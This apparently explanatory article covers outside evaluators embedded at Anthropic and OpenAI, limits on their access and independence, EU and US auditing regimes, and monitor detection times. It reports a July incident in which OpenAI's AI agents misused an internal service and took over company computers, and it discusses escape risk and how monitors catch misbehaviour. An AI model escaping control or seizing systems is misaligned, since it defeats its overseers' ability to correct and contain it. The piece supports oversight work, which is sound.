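| METR at Anthropic | Risks from models and safety practices | Six people, employee-like | Redactions, but no veto |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitors | Versions of the model and records from that run | Redactions and possible delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | As above; what staff say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
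| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with selected models and tests | As above; nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers working inside OpenAI | As above; writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme but argues that it falls short of that promise, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they can see anything more. But Transluce takes no payment for the work and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Goodfire's work looks more like consulting, since its main readers are OpenAI's researchers.

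The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction for anyone studying escape, because an internal model did most of the damage in July. If Transluce found a similar problem in another internal model, the public would not learn of it from the published report. The full version would go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on it.

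METR's independence is also in dispute. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published a month before the arrangement began, argues that METR is not. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors get their authority from law.

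The first results partly answer the worry that evaluators are too friendly to the companies they assess. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The same day's results were less encouraging about openness. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was able to disclose the removal and describe the missing evidence in general terms, but readers can't check whether that evidence supports METR's conclusions. Both reports concern how much AI is speeding up AI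 research, so they are more useful for estimating development time than escape time.

More fundamentally, Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that an auditor needs a definite claim to check and an accepted way to check it. Companies rarely make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of their models, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. A claim such as "we would stop an unauthorised transfer of weights within an hour" would at least be specific enough to test.

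### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the July attack is a useful test of such arrangements because the investigators published their terms. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. OpenAI invited them back to answer questions and to fill gaps they had found in the data, and eventually gave them about 1,300 full transcripts. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI.

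The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, dates that OpenAI set. It excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later takeover of OpenAI's own computers, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes. The investigators therefore studied what the agents did, but not how quickly people noticed or whether the new safeguards would work. Their job also didn't include confirming OpenAI's account, which they did not see before publication. As a result, most of the detection and response times for OpenAI's side of the incident come from OpenAI alone.

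OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators reported that, apart from cases they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They said this worry had influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their findings. They deserve credit for admitting this, but it shows that an inspection is weaker when it depends on the company's invitation.

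### Legal powers and promised auditors

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models without an invitation, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

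Those questions bear directly on escape time, and the threat of a fine should make the answers more complete than a voluntary report. But the law may not cover the models that matter most. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* reports that some lawyers think an exemption for research covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission could examine a model on sale but not the less restricted one being tested.

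The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, relies on outside auditors. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire them by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may have to start before those standards are set. The auditors may also be organizations that already work with the companies. Anthropic mentioned its Accord pledge when it announced METR's access, and OpenAI presented its four assessors as part of its compliance, according to Mowshowitz.

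### A verdict or a detection time?

The IAEA checks declared sites regularly, so a large loss of nuclear material there shouldn't go unnoticed for much longer than the gap between visits.

The reports on AI companies have so far mostly given judgements about a particular date. METR's November review concerned models as they stood on 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a month ending on 16 March. OpenAI's agents began misusing the company's internal service five weeks later, in April, so an assessment of the risk in March could be correct and still give no warning of the misuse.

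METR's work on OpenAI's monitors comes closest to measuring detection. OpenAI says the two organisations recently carried out a stress test of the monitors and have provisionally agreed on another assessment. Such a test can measure the share of bad behaviour the monitors catch. To measure detection time, the evaluators would also have to record how long the monitors took to raise an alarm and when somebody acted on it. A monitor that caught 95 percent of attempts, but only after two days, would be little use against a model that could escape in an hour. The evaluators would have to repeat the test for each important new model.

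Evaluators who stay inside a company and have employee-like access could also measure how long staff took, in real incidents, to find out that a model had broken a rule. Amodei's September pledge included reporting incidents among these evaluators' duties. A published series of such delays would be more informative than a single test, though it would omit incidents nobody discovered.

IAEA inspectors also depend on consent, as Iran showed when it shut them out. But the IAEA's agreements with states specify what inspectors are entitled to see, so other governments can tell what Iran is withholding. OpenAI negotiates the scope separately for each assessment, and a company can leave out its response times without breaking any rule.
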